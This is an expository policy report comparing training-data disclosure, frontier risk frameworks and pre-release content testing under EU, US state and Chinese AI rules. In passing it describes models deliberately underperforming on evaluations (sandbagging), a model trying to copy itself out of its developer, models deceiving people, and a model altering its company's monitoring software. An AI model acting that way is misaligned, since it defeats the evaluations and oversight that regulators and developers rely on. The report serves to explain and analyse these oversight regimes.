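Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

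### China's data records

Chinese law has no equivalent of the EU's single technical file. The 2023 measures on generative AI set conditions for training data, and a provider needs records to prove it met them. Article 7 requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 contains the underlying privacy rules. Jernite and colleagues explain that these rules treat sensitive information separately.

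Article 8 covers annotation, in which people label or rate examples for the model to learn from. Providers must write clear rules for annotators, train them and check samples of their work.

Technical standards set more detailed requirements. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance asking providers to keep the licence for an open dataset, collection records for data they gathered themselves, the contract for data they bought, and proof of users' permission to train on their conversations. Providers were also asked to put someone in charge of intellectual property and to test samples of the data. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the guidance in November 2025 and follows the same approach. It is formally voluntary, but the authorities use it when they review filings.

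Article 19 of the measures requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, and the measures don't require a public summary. The measures serve content control as well as privacy and copyright. Jernite and colleagues count the filing requirements among the ways the state influences what goes into training data.

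### One model under three regimes

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model crawled most of its training data from the web, licensed a newspaper's archive, added its users' chats and hired annotators to rate answers. It sells the model to European companies and a US agency, and runs public chatbots in California and China. The table shows what each reader could learn from the documentation required by the duties described here.

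| Fact | EU AI Office, on request | Companies building on the model in the EU | EU public | California public | US agency | Chinese authorities, on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters | 4.0 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | No | No | If on the model card | No specific duty |
| 15 trillion training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | No | Broad size band | Range | If on the model card | Yes |
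| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 | No | No | No | If on the model card | No specific duty |
| Crawled websites | How the developer chose and collected the data | Only that it crawled the web | Largest domains | Sources, in outline | If on the model card | Sources and collection records |
| Newspaper licence | How it obtained the rights | Only that it used private data | That it licensed data | That it licensed data, and the source or owner | If on the model card | The contract |
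| Users' chats | That it used them, and how it selected them | That it used them | That it used them | Whether they include personal information | If on the model card | Users' permission |
| Annotators' instructions | Methods, in outline | No | No | No | No specific request | The rules |
| Political-bias tests | Results, if it ran any | No | No | No | Results, if the agency asks | No specific duty |

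The training data summary required in California might name a newspaper, and the one required in the European Union might list the websites the developer crawled most. A journalist at that newspaper could not tell from either summary whether the developer had trained the model on one of her articles.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured developers' openness since 2023. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power behind a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information.

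The average score on the index was 41 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the latest fall may come from new indicators and a different set of companies, but part of it reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still ranked among the top three. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, too large a drop to attribute confidently to the new criteria. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index also reflects how much effort a company put into taking part.

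Developers disclosed least about training data, compute, and how people use their models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly for information about how their models are used, such as usage policies.

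The index scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which came out before the EU's documentation duties began. It therefore provides a baseline for judging the new laws but can't yet show whether they work.

### Trade secrets, security and the case for disclosure

xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible for specific purchases. A competitor that learned which archive had improved Grok could try to license the same one.

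The trade-secret objection is much less plausible for what developers have published. xAI's California page names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, and a rival would learn almost nothing from them. California's lawyers say the company hasn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to reveal. The weak point in the state's case is that the law doesn't define how much detail is enough. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked at the November hearing where the state's power to demand information ends.

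Disclosure also carries security risks. Someone who knows a chatbot's filters and standing instructions can look for ways around them, and a list of crawled websites could help an attacker choose where to plant misleading text for the next model to learn from. Naming the largest domains seems to add little risk, since anyone can guess that developers crawl them. The more sensitive details go to regulators or government buyers, but a regulator that collects many such files becomes a target for spies.

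Supporters of disclosure say the public has a stake in the data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that companies shouldn't decide alone what people get to know about their systems. CAIDP, another advocacy group, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* to xAI's claim of trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works that the company obtained from others.

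The EU separates confidential from public information, so regulators can examine details that competitors never see. This addresses much of the trade-secret objection but helps authors less. A novelist needs to know whether a developer used her book before she can enforce her copyright, and neither the EU nor California requires public summaries to list individual works.

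## Risk frameworks and safety reports for the most capable models

Technical documentation shows how a developer built a model, but not whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The EU's Code of Practice and the laws of three US states therefore call for two more documents for the most capable models. The first is a framework that sets out how the developer will assess and limit large-scale risks, and the second is a report that gives the results for one model. China's counterparts to these documents are voluntary.

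### What Article 55 requires

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

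The article does not specify an acceptable level of risk or a particular test. Most of the detail is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers far more demanding than current industry practice. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has all four duties. Until a harmonised standard exists, it must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta refused to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. It can choose different methods, but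 the Code remains the obvious benchmark for judging them.

### One model through the Code of Practice

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections has signed the Code and wants to sell the model in Europe. Training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so EU law presumes the model carries systemic risk. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the following steps for the developer.

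The developer must approve its risk framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes risk tiers and the safeguards the developer would need at each one, and estimates when the developer's models will reach the next tier. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer can still change a tier after seeing a model's results, but it must explain the change in a changelog, and the framework must stay at least "state-of-the-art".

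**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples that ranges from major accidents to the concentration of power. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The developer writes scenarios for each risk. A biology scenario might describe a small group with some laboratory training using the model to get past the steps where such groups usually fail.

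To analyse the risks, the developer gathers evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and then tests the model itself. For the biology scenario, it could run an "uplift study", which compares how well novices do with and without the model's help.

The Code's testing rules address common reasons a dangerous model can look harmless. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test even if it could answer the questions, so testers need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and use methods that reduce the chance of it deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must usually test the model as well.

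The developer uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a label such as "moderate". Labels are easier to defend because later events can rarely prove them wrong.

**Comparing the results with the tiers.** Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and for each risk at least one must lie above what the model can do. Suppose the developer's upper biology tier starts where 30% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help. In its trial, 24% succeed with the model and 10% without it. The Code requires a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. With a margin of eight percentage points, the developer has to treat 24% as 32%, so the model reaches the tier.

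The Code doesn't specify where to set any tier. METR has published a template with sample wording, including a cyber tier for a model that can carry out attacks autonomously, but developers can write their own.

**Applying safeguards.** A developer may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, block certain outputs, train the model to refuse, or give access only to vetted users. It then has to test these safeguards against people trying to defeat them. If a filter cuts the novices' success rate to 12%, and testers who try to get around it reach 15%, adding the margin brings the figure to 23%. The developer could then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

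That argument fails if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. The Code therefore requires safeguards suited to how the developer releases the model.

The developer must also protect the weights against theft by attackers such as insiders or a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Under the Code, insider threats include a model trying to copy itself out of the company. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

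The developer may continue to develop, use or sell the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval for its decision.

By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These samples let officials see, for instance, whether a model failed a task or only ran out of time. The report also covers the limits of the safeguards and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. The developer can redact the report only where national security laws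 require it.

If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before officials see the test results. For its most capable models, a developer must normally update the report every six months, and sooner if new evidence undermines its reasons for release.

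The public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can also skip the summary and the outside evaluation for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

The Code's value depends heavily on whether officials have time to read these reports. On the day the Commission published the Code, the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

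### The frameworks and reports in three US states

The 400-billion-parameter model is too small for the American frontier laws. If the developer, with annual revenue of $1 billion, trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations, it becomes a large frontier developer in California, and will become one in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to have a framework that covers ten topics. The developer must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics include outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents and internal governance. The developer must review the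 framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same ten topics as California's law, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles them, rather than only how the developer "approaches" them. New York's regulator can also issue rules that require developers to submit their frameworks or report more information. The list in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's wording.

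All three laws cover only catastrophic risk as defined earlier, with its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, lists three exclusions in California's definition, and New York and Illinois have the same ones. Developers don't have to count:

- information that is available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model
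- lawful activity by the federal government
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute

The first exclusion can be hard to apply. A toxin's structure may be in a textbook, but a model can also explain why a particular attempt to make the toxin failed, which a textbook can't do. Under the single-incident rule, if a model helped criminals carry out 20 unrelated attacks that each killed four people, the 80 deaths would not meet the definition. The federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, drops this rule, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The state definition covers manipulation of voters, one of the Code's four risks, only if it leads to such an incident.

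The transparency report is much shorter than the EU's model report. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card is enough if it contains this information. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form so that outsiders can verify the claims more easily.

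The states have more specific rules on internal use. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. In California, these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York and Illinois, the developer needs the agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

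None of the laws specifies what an internal-use summary must contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note how little guidance exists and propose that developers report on a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and who is responsible for it. Information about uses matters a great deal for a model that writes much of its successor's code, because officials would need to know, for example, whether the model can change the company's own monitoring software.

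Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. European officials normally see the unredacted framework and report, while California officials may have only the version on the company's website.

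| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary; one way to meet Article 55 | Binding | Binding from 2027 | Binding from 2027 |
| Start of framework duty | Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Risks | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
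| Report on a new model | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release, with machine-readable summaries |
| Internal use | Part of the model report | Summaries to the state, usually quarterly | Summaries to the state, usually quarterly | Summaries to the state, usually quarterly |
| Redactions in the main documents | None in the AI Office's copy of the framework; in the model report, only where national security laws require them | Trade secrets, security, safety and other laws | Same as California | Same as California |

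Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the framework and audit duties in Illinois begin in January 2028. The act doesn't delay the start of transparency reports, so these seem to be due from January 2027. During 2027, large developers would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though in practice they can use the one they wrote for California.

On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match all three laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

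### Following a framework or meeting a safety level

The state laws require developers to follow the frameworks they write, but do not set a required level of safety. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, and 40% of novices complete the laboratory procedure when using either one. The first company has promised in its framework to withhold any model that reaches 30%, and the second has promised to withhold any model that reaches 60%. If both release their models, only the first breaks the law, although the danger to the public is the same.

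This gives companies a reason to make weaker or vaguer commitments. If a company says it will pause development at a stated score, anyone can check whether it broke that commitment, but a company that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly break it at all. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that hid a bad test result would violate that rule, but one that openly set a lax threshold would not.

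State legislators have tried to go further by banning the release of some models. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature passed it in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The 2026 amendments replaced it with provisions modeled on California's SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as taking a "very light-touch approach".

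Hochul had a point because a developer can't easily tell in advance what a court would call unreasonable. But regulators in other industries set levels of acceptable risk. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can work towards that figure because they have decades of data on how parts fail, whereas there is no comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks.

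The EU comes closer to setting a required level of safety but does not set one. Signatories choose their own risk tiers, but they must justify them and withhold a model if its risk is unacceptable. Article 55 also requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to reduce that risk, regardless of what is in its framework. The AI Office could therefore object to a lax tier, while California's law gives officials no clear basis for doing so. Under the federal discussion draft, licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's measures were adequate as well as whether it had followed its framework.

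### China's voluntary counterparts

China has no binding equivalent of these frameworks. The nearest official document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the CAC's guidance. The document is guidance for government, industry and researchers, not a framework that a company writes about its own models.

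Its list of dangers nonetheless overlaps with the Code's, including the misuse of AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that advanced systems could escape human control. It suggests grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. But it doesn't require developers to set thresholds, withhold a dangerous model or submit reports, and it carries no penalties.

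In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), also made commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They pledged to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. These pledges aren't binding either. They resemble the promises Western companies made before the EU and California turned some of them into legal duties.

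Few of these promises have led to published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers against the Code's measures. It lists a framework for each of the five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Chinese authorities could give the voluntary guidance force indirectly. They already use a formally voluntary standard on generative AI when they review filings, and they could do the same with a future standard on catastrophic risk. For now, China requires developers to prove much more about a chatbot's political answers than about its knowledge of pathogens.

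### How published frameworks compare

At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the fullest comparison. It scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

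The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company matched the best in the group on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
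| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

These figures don't measure legal compliance, because the researchers used their own criteria, many of which have no counterpart in the state laws. A company could satisfy California's law by describing how it approaches each of the ten topics and still get a low score. The study also assesses companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a score doesn't show how careful a company's engineers are. It is most useful as a baseline, since it came out before California's framework requirement took effect.

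Several of the detailed findings bear on the legal requirements. Many companies defined their thresholds with words such as "severe" but gave no way to measure them. California's law appears to allow this, but the Code requires measurable tiers. Most frameworks scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody has yet listed, whereas the Code calls for open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour.

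The Code also describes a governance structure that it presumes to be sufficient. Under this structure, a senior executive monitors risk without also running research or product development, and an internal audit function supports the people who check the process. The median score for having such an executive was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Signatories can use a different structure but would have to show that it works. California requires companies to describe their "internal governance practices" but lets them decide what form those practices take.

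Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The Code now requires signatories to keep a changelog, and the state laws require large frontier developers to publish their reasons for any material change. These requirements make it easier to see when a company weakens its commitments, but don't prevent it from doing so.

The International AI Safety Report also found that many frameworks don't link a model's capabilities to real-world harm. For example, a score of 70% on a virology test means little until someone works out what a person could do with that much help. The Code's scenarios and risk modelling are meant to supply that link, but the state laws don't mention either. The report also cites a study of how well companies kept earlier voluntary promises. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing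 model weights.

### Who should set the thresholds

Supporters of developer-written thresholds argue that the science is too young for governments to set them. A legislature that had chosen a benchmark score in 2024 would probably have picked a test that models soon mastered or one that proved a poor measure of danger. Developers can also test models before release, see how customers use them afterward and revise a threshold in weeks, whereas amending a statute can take years.

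In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a response to two risks: governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They argue that letting companies design their own risk management, but making them disclose the evidence, gives lawmakers a better basis for later rules. The idea of "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The approach depends on verification, and Singer and colleagues say that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

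The main objection is that developers judge themselves. A company that has spent heavily on training a model loses money each month it delays release, and the people who decide whether the model has crossed a threshold work for that company. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave room for discretion at the crucial moment, with phrases such as "as appropriate", and don't make clear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. If one developer releases a dangerous model, the others can argue that theirs add little further risk, and standards fall across the industry.

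Outsiders also can't assess a threshold without knowing how much risk the company is willing to accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining this tolerance. A government could require each company to state it, for example as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 50 people, and still let the company choose the tests. The estimates would be rough, but regulators and the public could see which companies were accepting more risk and ask them why.

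The argument that the science is immature is strongest for risk analysis, where a company that copied all of its competitors' best practices would still score only 39%. It is much weaker for governance, where the same company would score 75%. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint an independent risk officer, give someone a veto over release or set up an internal audit, and other industries have done so for decades. Lawmakers could require these measures now and leave the capability thresholds to developers until the tests improve.

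## Content testing and filing before release in China

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in China must first let officials try it out, which developers in California and the EU don't have to do. The company must also hand over its own test results, which mostly concern the content of the chatbot's answers.

### From finished model to public launch

A company in China that trains a large language model and builds a public chatbot on it faces two procedures with similar names. Algorithm filing comes from the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms. Generative AI filing, which lawyers and local officials often call large-model filing, is newer and much harder to complete.

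The 2023 measures on generative AI mention only a security assessment and algorithm filing. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that a more demanding procedure, generative AI filing, developed in practice. Bit Wise found that algorithm filing was largely a formality, whereas generative AI filing involved repeated testing by the authorities.

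Guangzhou's municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology describes both types of filing in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*. For algorithm filing, the company submits its own details and then those of the algorithm, along with a signed undertaking, an account of who is responsible for algorithm safety, a self-assessment, and a description of the algorithm for publication. The 2022 provisions give companies ten working days after launch to file, so the procedure registers algorithms rather than controlling their release. Firms that supply deep-synthesis technology to other companies' services must also file (Xie, Ren and Zhou 2026, *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*).

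Generative AI filing comes before launch. The Guangzhou guide divides it into six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and obtains the filing form.
2. It gathers the documents, including its service agreement, privacy policy, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It tests the model, writes a safety assessment report and sets up test accounts.
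4. It gives the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. Officials there review the documents and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company changes the model or the documents and resubmits. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the national CAC.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list, or the company has to start again.

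The company gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its added moderation on and one with it off. Many chatbots have a separate filter that blocks forbidden text before the user sees it. Officials can use the unmoderated account to check whether the model itself produces such text.

The company can write the safety assessment report itself or hire an outside agency. Under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), the guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) that shaped the early filings, three people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person who checked its legality. The report marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence. A company may state that it does not meet a requirement if it explains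 why and what it plans to do, so the decision is left to officials.

Outsiders don't know exactly what those officials ask the model. Bit Wise found no official account of the tests, but everyone interviewed expected political and other content to be the priority. Some lawyers said the CAC gave the testing to outside agencies, and they disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents. According to the guide, the provincial office in Guangdong does run tests.

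One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies repeat this process for a long time. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that filings there now took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Since 9 November, companies across China have used a single website for generative AI, algorithm and deep synthesis filings, which the CAC announced in its *Notice on the Launch of the Filing System for New Internet Technologies and Applications* (2026).

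### Full filing, registration and the official counts

A business that builds on someone else's filed model can usually take a shorter route, called registration. If a travel company's chatbot sends each question directly to a filed model through a programming interface, the local CAC office registers the chatbot and issues a number. The company doesn't have to write a safety assessment report, although under the Guangzhou guide it still submits test accounts, blocked keywords and test questions.

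| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A video app's recommendation algorithm | A chatbot on the company's own model | An app that calls a filed model |
| Timing in the rules or official guides | Within ten working days of launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Company's assessment | Algorithm self-assessment | Full safety assessment report | No safety assessment report |
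| Official testing | Largely a review of documents | Provincial tests, then national review | Local review |

Whether an app needs the full filing or only registration depends on who controls the model. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells filing services, advises that anyone who fine-tunes a model's weights, or runs an open-weight model independently, will probably need the full filing. An app that only adds its own prompts to a filed model may need only registration. This makes sense for the travel chatbot, but prompts can change a model's behaviour so much that the same filed model can book hotels in one app and play a jealous partner in a role-play in another.

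By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications or functions, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing (September to October 2026)* (2026). Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations came in September and October. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, as MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in the next ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds.

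These counts include only successes. The CAC doesn't publish rejections or the number of companies still waiting, so nobody can calculate an overall pass rate. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate by the news site 36Kr that only about 45% of China's 305 models had been through the process, but 60 of the 305 came from research institutes that may never have wanted to launch them.

The list also records model families rather than individual versions, as ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 appear as one entry. Services must display the name and filing number of the model they use, but a user who looks up the number learns only that officials approved some version of the model, which the company may since have replaced.

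### The 31 risks and the tests for them

The 2024 technical document TC260-003 gave companies their first detailed account of what to test. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The new standard keeps nearly all of the earlier document's numerical requirements. Several companies that have to pass the tests, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

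Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
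| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, unhelpful answers | 20 |

None of the 31 listed risks mentions biological weapons or loss of human control. TC260-003 included a request that providers watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make such weapons, but no test for these behaviors.

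Before collecting training data from a website or supplier, the company samples the source for "illegal and unhealthy" content, which in practice means the 29 risks in the first four groups. If more than 5% of the sample contains such content, the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it samples the data again and may not train on data from any source that exceeds 5%.

The company must then filter all the remaining data and check the result. People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the whole dataset, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. Under the 2025 standard, the company draws these samples separately for text, images, audio and video.

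With 4,000 items, a 96% pass mark allows 160 bad ones. The sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, but the amount of bad material allowed in the full dataset can still be enormous. For example, 2% of a 15-trillion-token dataset is 300 billion tokens. A filter that meets the standard reduces what a model can learn about a banned subject but does not come close to eliminating it.

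To test the model's answers, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every type of output. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses the topics of the other 870. It must update the bank at least once a month.

The company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. Human reviewers check the answers, and at least 90% must contain none of the 31 risks. The company must also reach 90% on at least 1,000 questions using automated checks. The automated checks use a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories.

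The 90% pass mark applies to model-generated content, which GB/T 45654-2025 defines as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. This partly explains why the mark is so lenient, since a filter can still stop many of the failing answers from reaching the user.

**Refusals.** The company needs two more question banks, because a model that refused every question would do very well on the content test. Each bank must have at least 500 questions. One contains questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks. The other contains questions that it must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

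The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. With 300 questions from each bank, it may wrongly answer up to 15 and wrongly refuse up to 15. The sampling error near those limits is about 2.5 percentage points either way.

The second limit prevents a chatbot from using the easiest form of censorship, which is refusing every question that mentions Chinese history. The chatbot has to identify which questions about history are acceptable and give acceptable answers to them.

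The 2025 standard drops a few of the requirements in TC260-003. It no longer includes the ban on training on information that Chinese law blocks, or the rule that providers building on another company's foundation model must use a filed one, although registration still depends on using a filed model. Other parts are more detailed, and CSET's translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

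### What a 90 percent pass rate shows

With 1,000 questions and a 90% pass mark, the model may give 100 unacceptable answers. A different draw of 1,000 questions would produce a slightly different score. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, gives:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. If a model scores 90%, the share of acceptable answers it would give to a very large bank of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 92%. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the test draws half of them, and the error in estimating the model's score on that bank falls to about 1.3 points.

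A model close to the line needs some luck.

| True rate | Chance of passing on one draw of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | About half |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The published method doesn't stop a company from drawing a new sample of questions and testing again. A model with a true rate of 89% has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five independent draws. This problem is modest, because a model at 89% isn't much worse than one at 90%, and the problems with the questions themselves are more serious.

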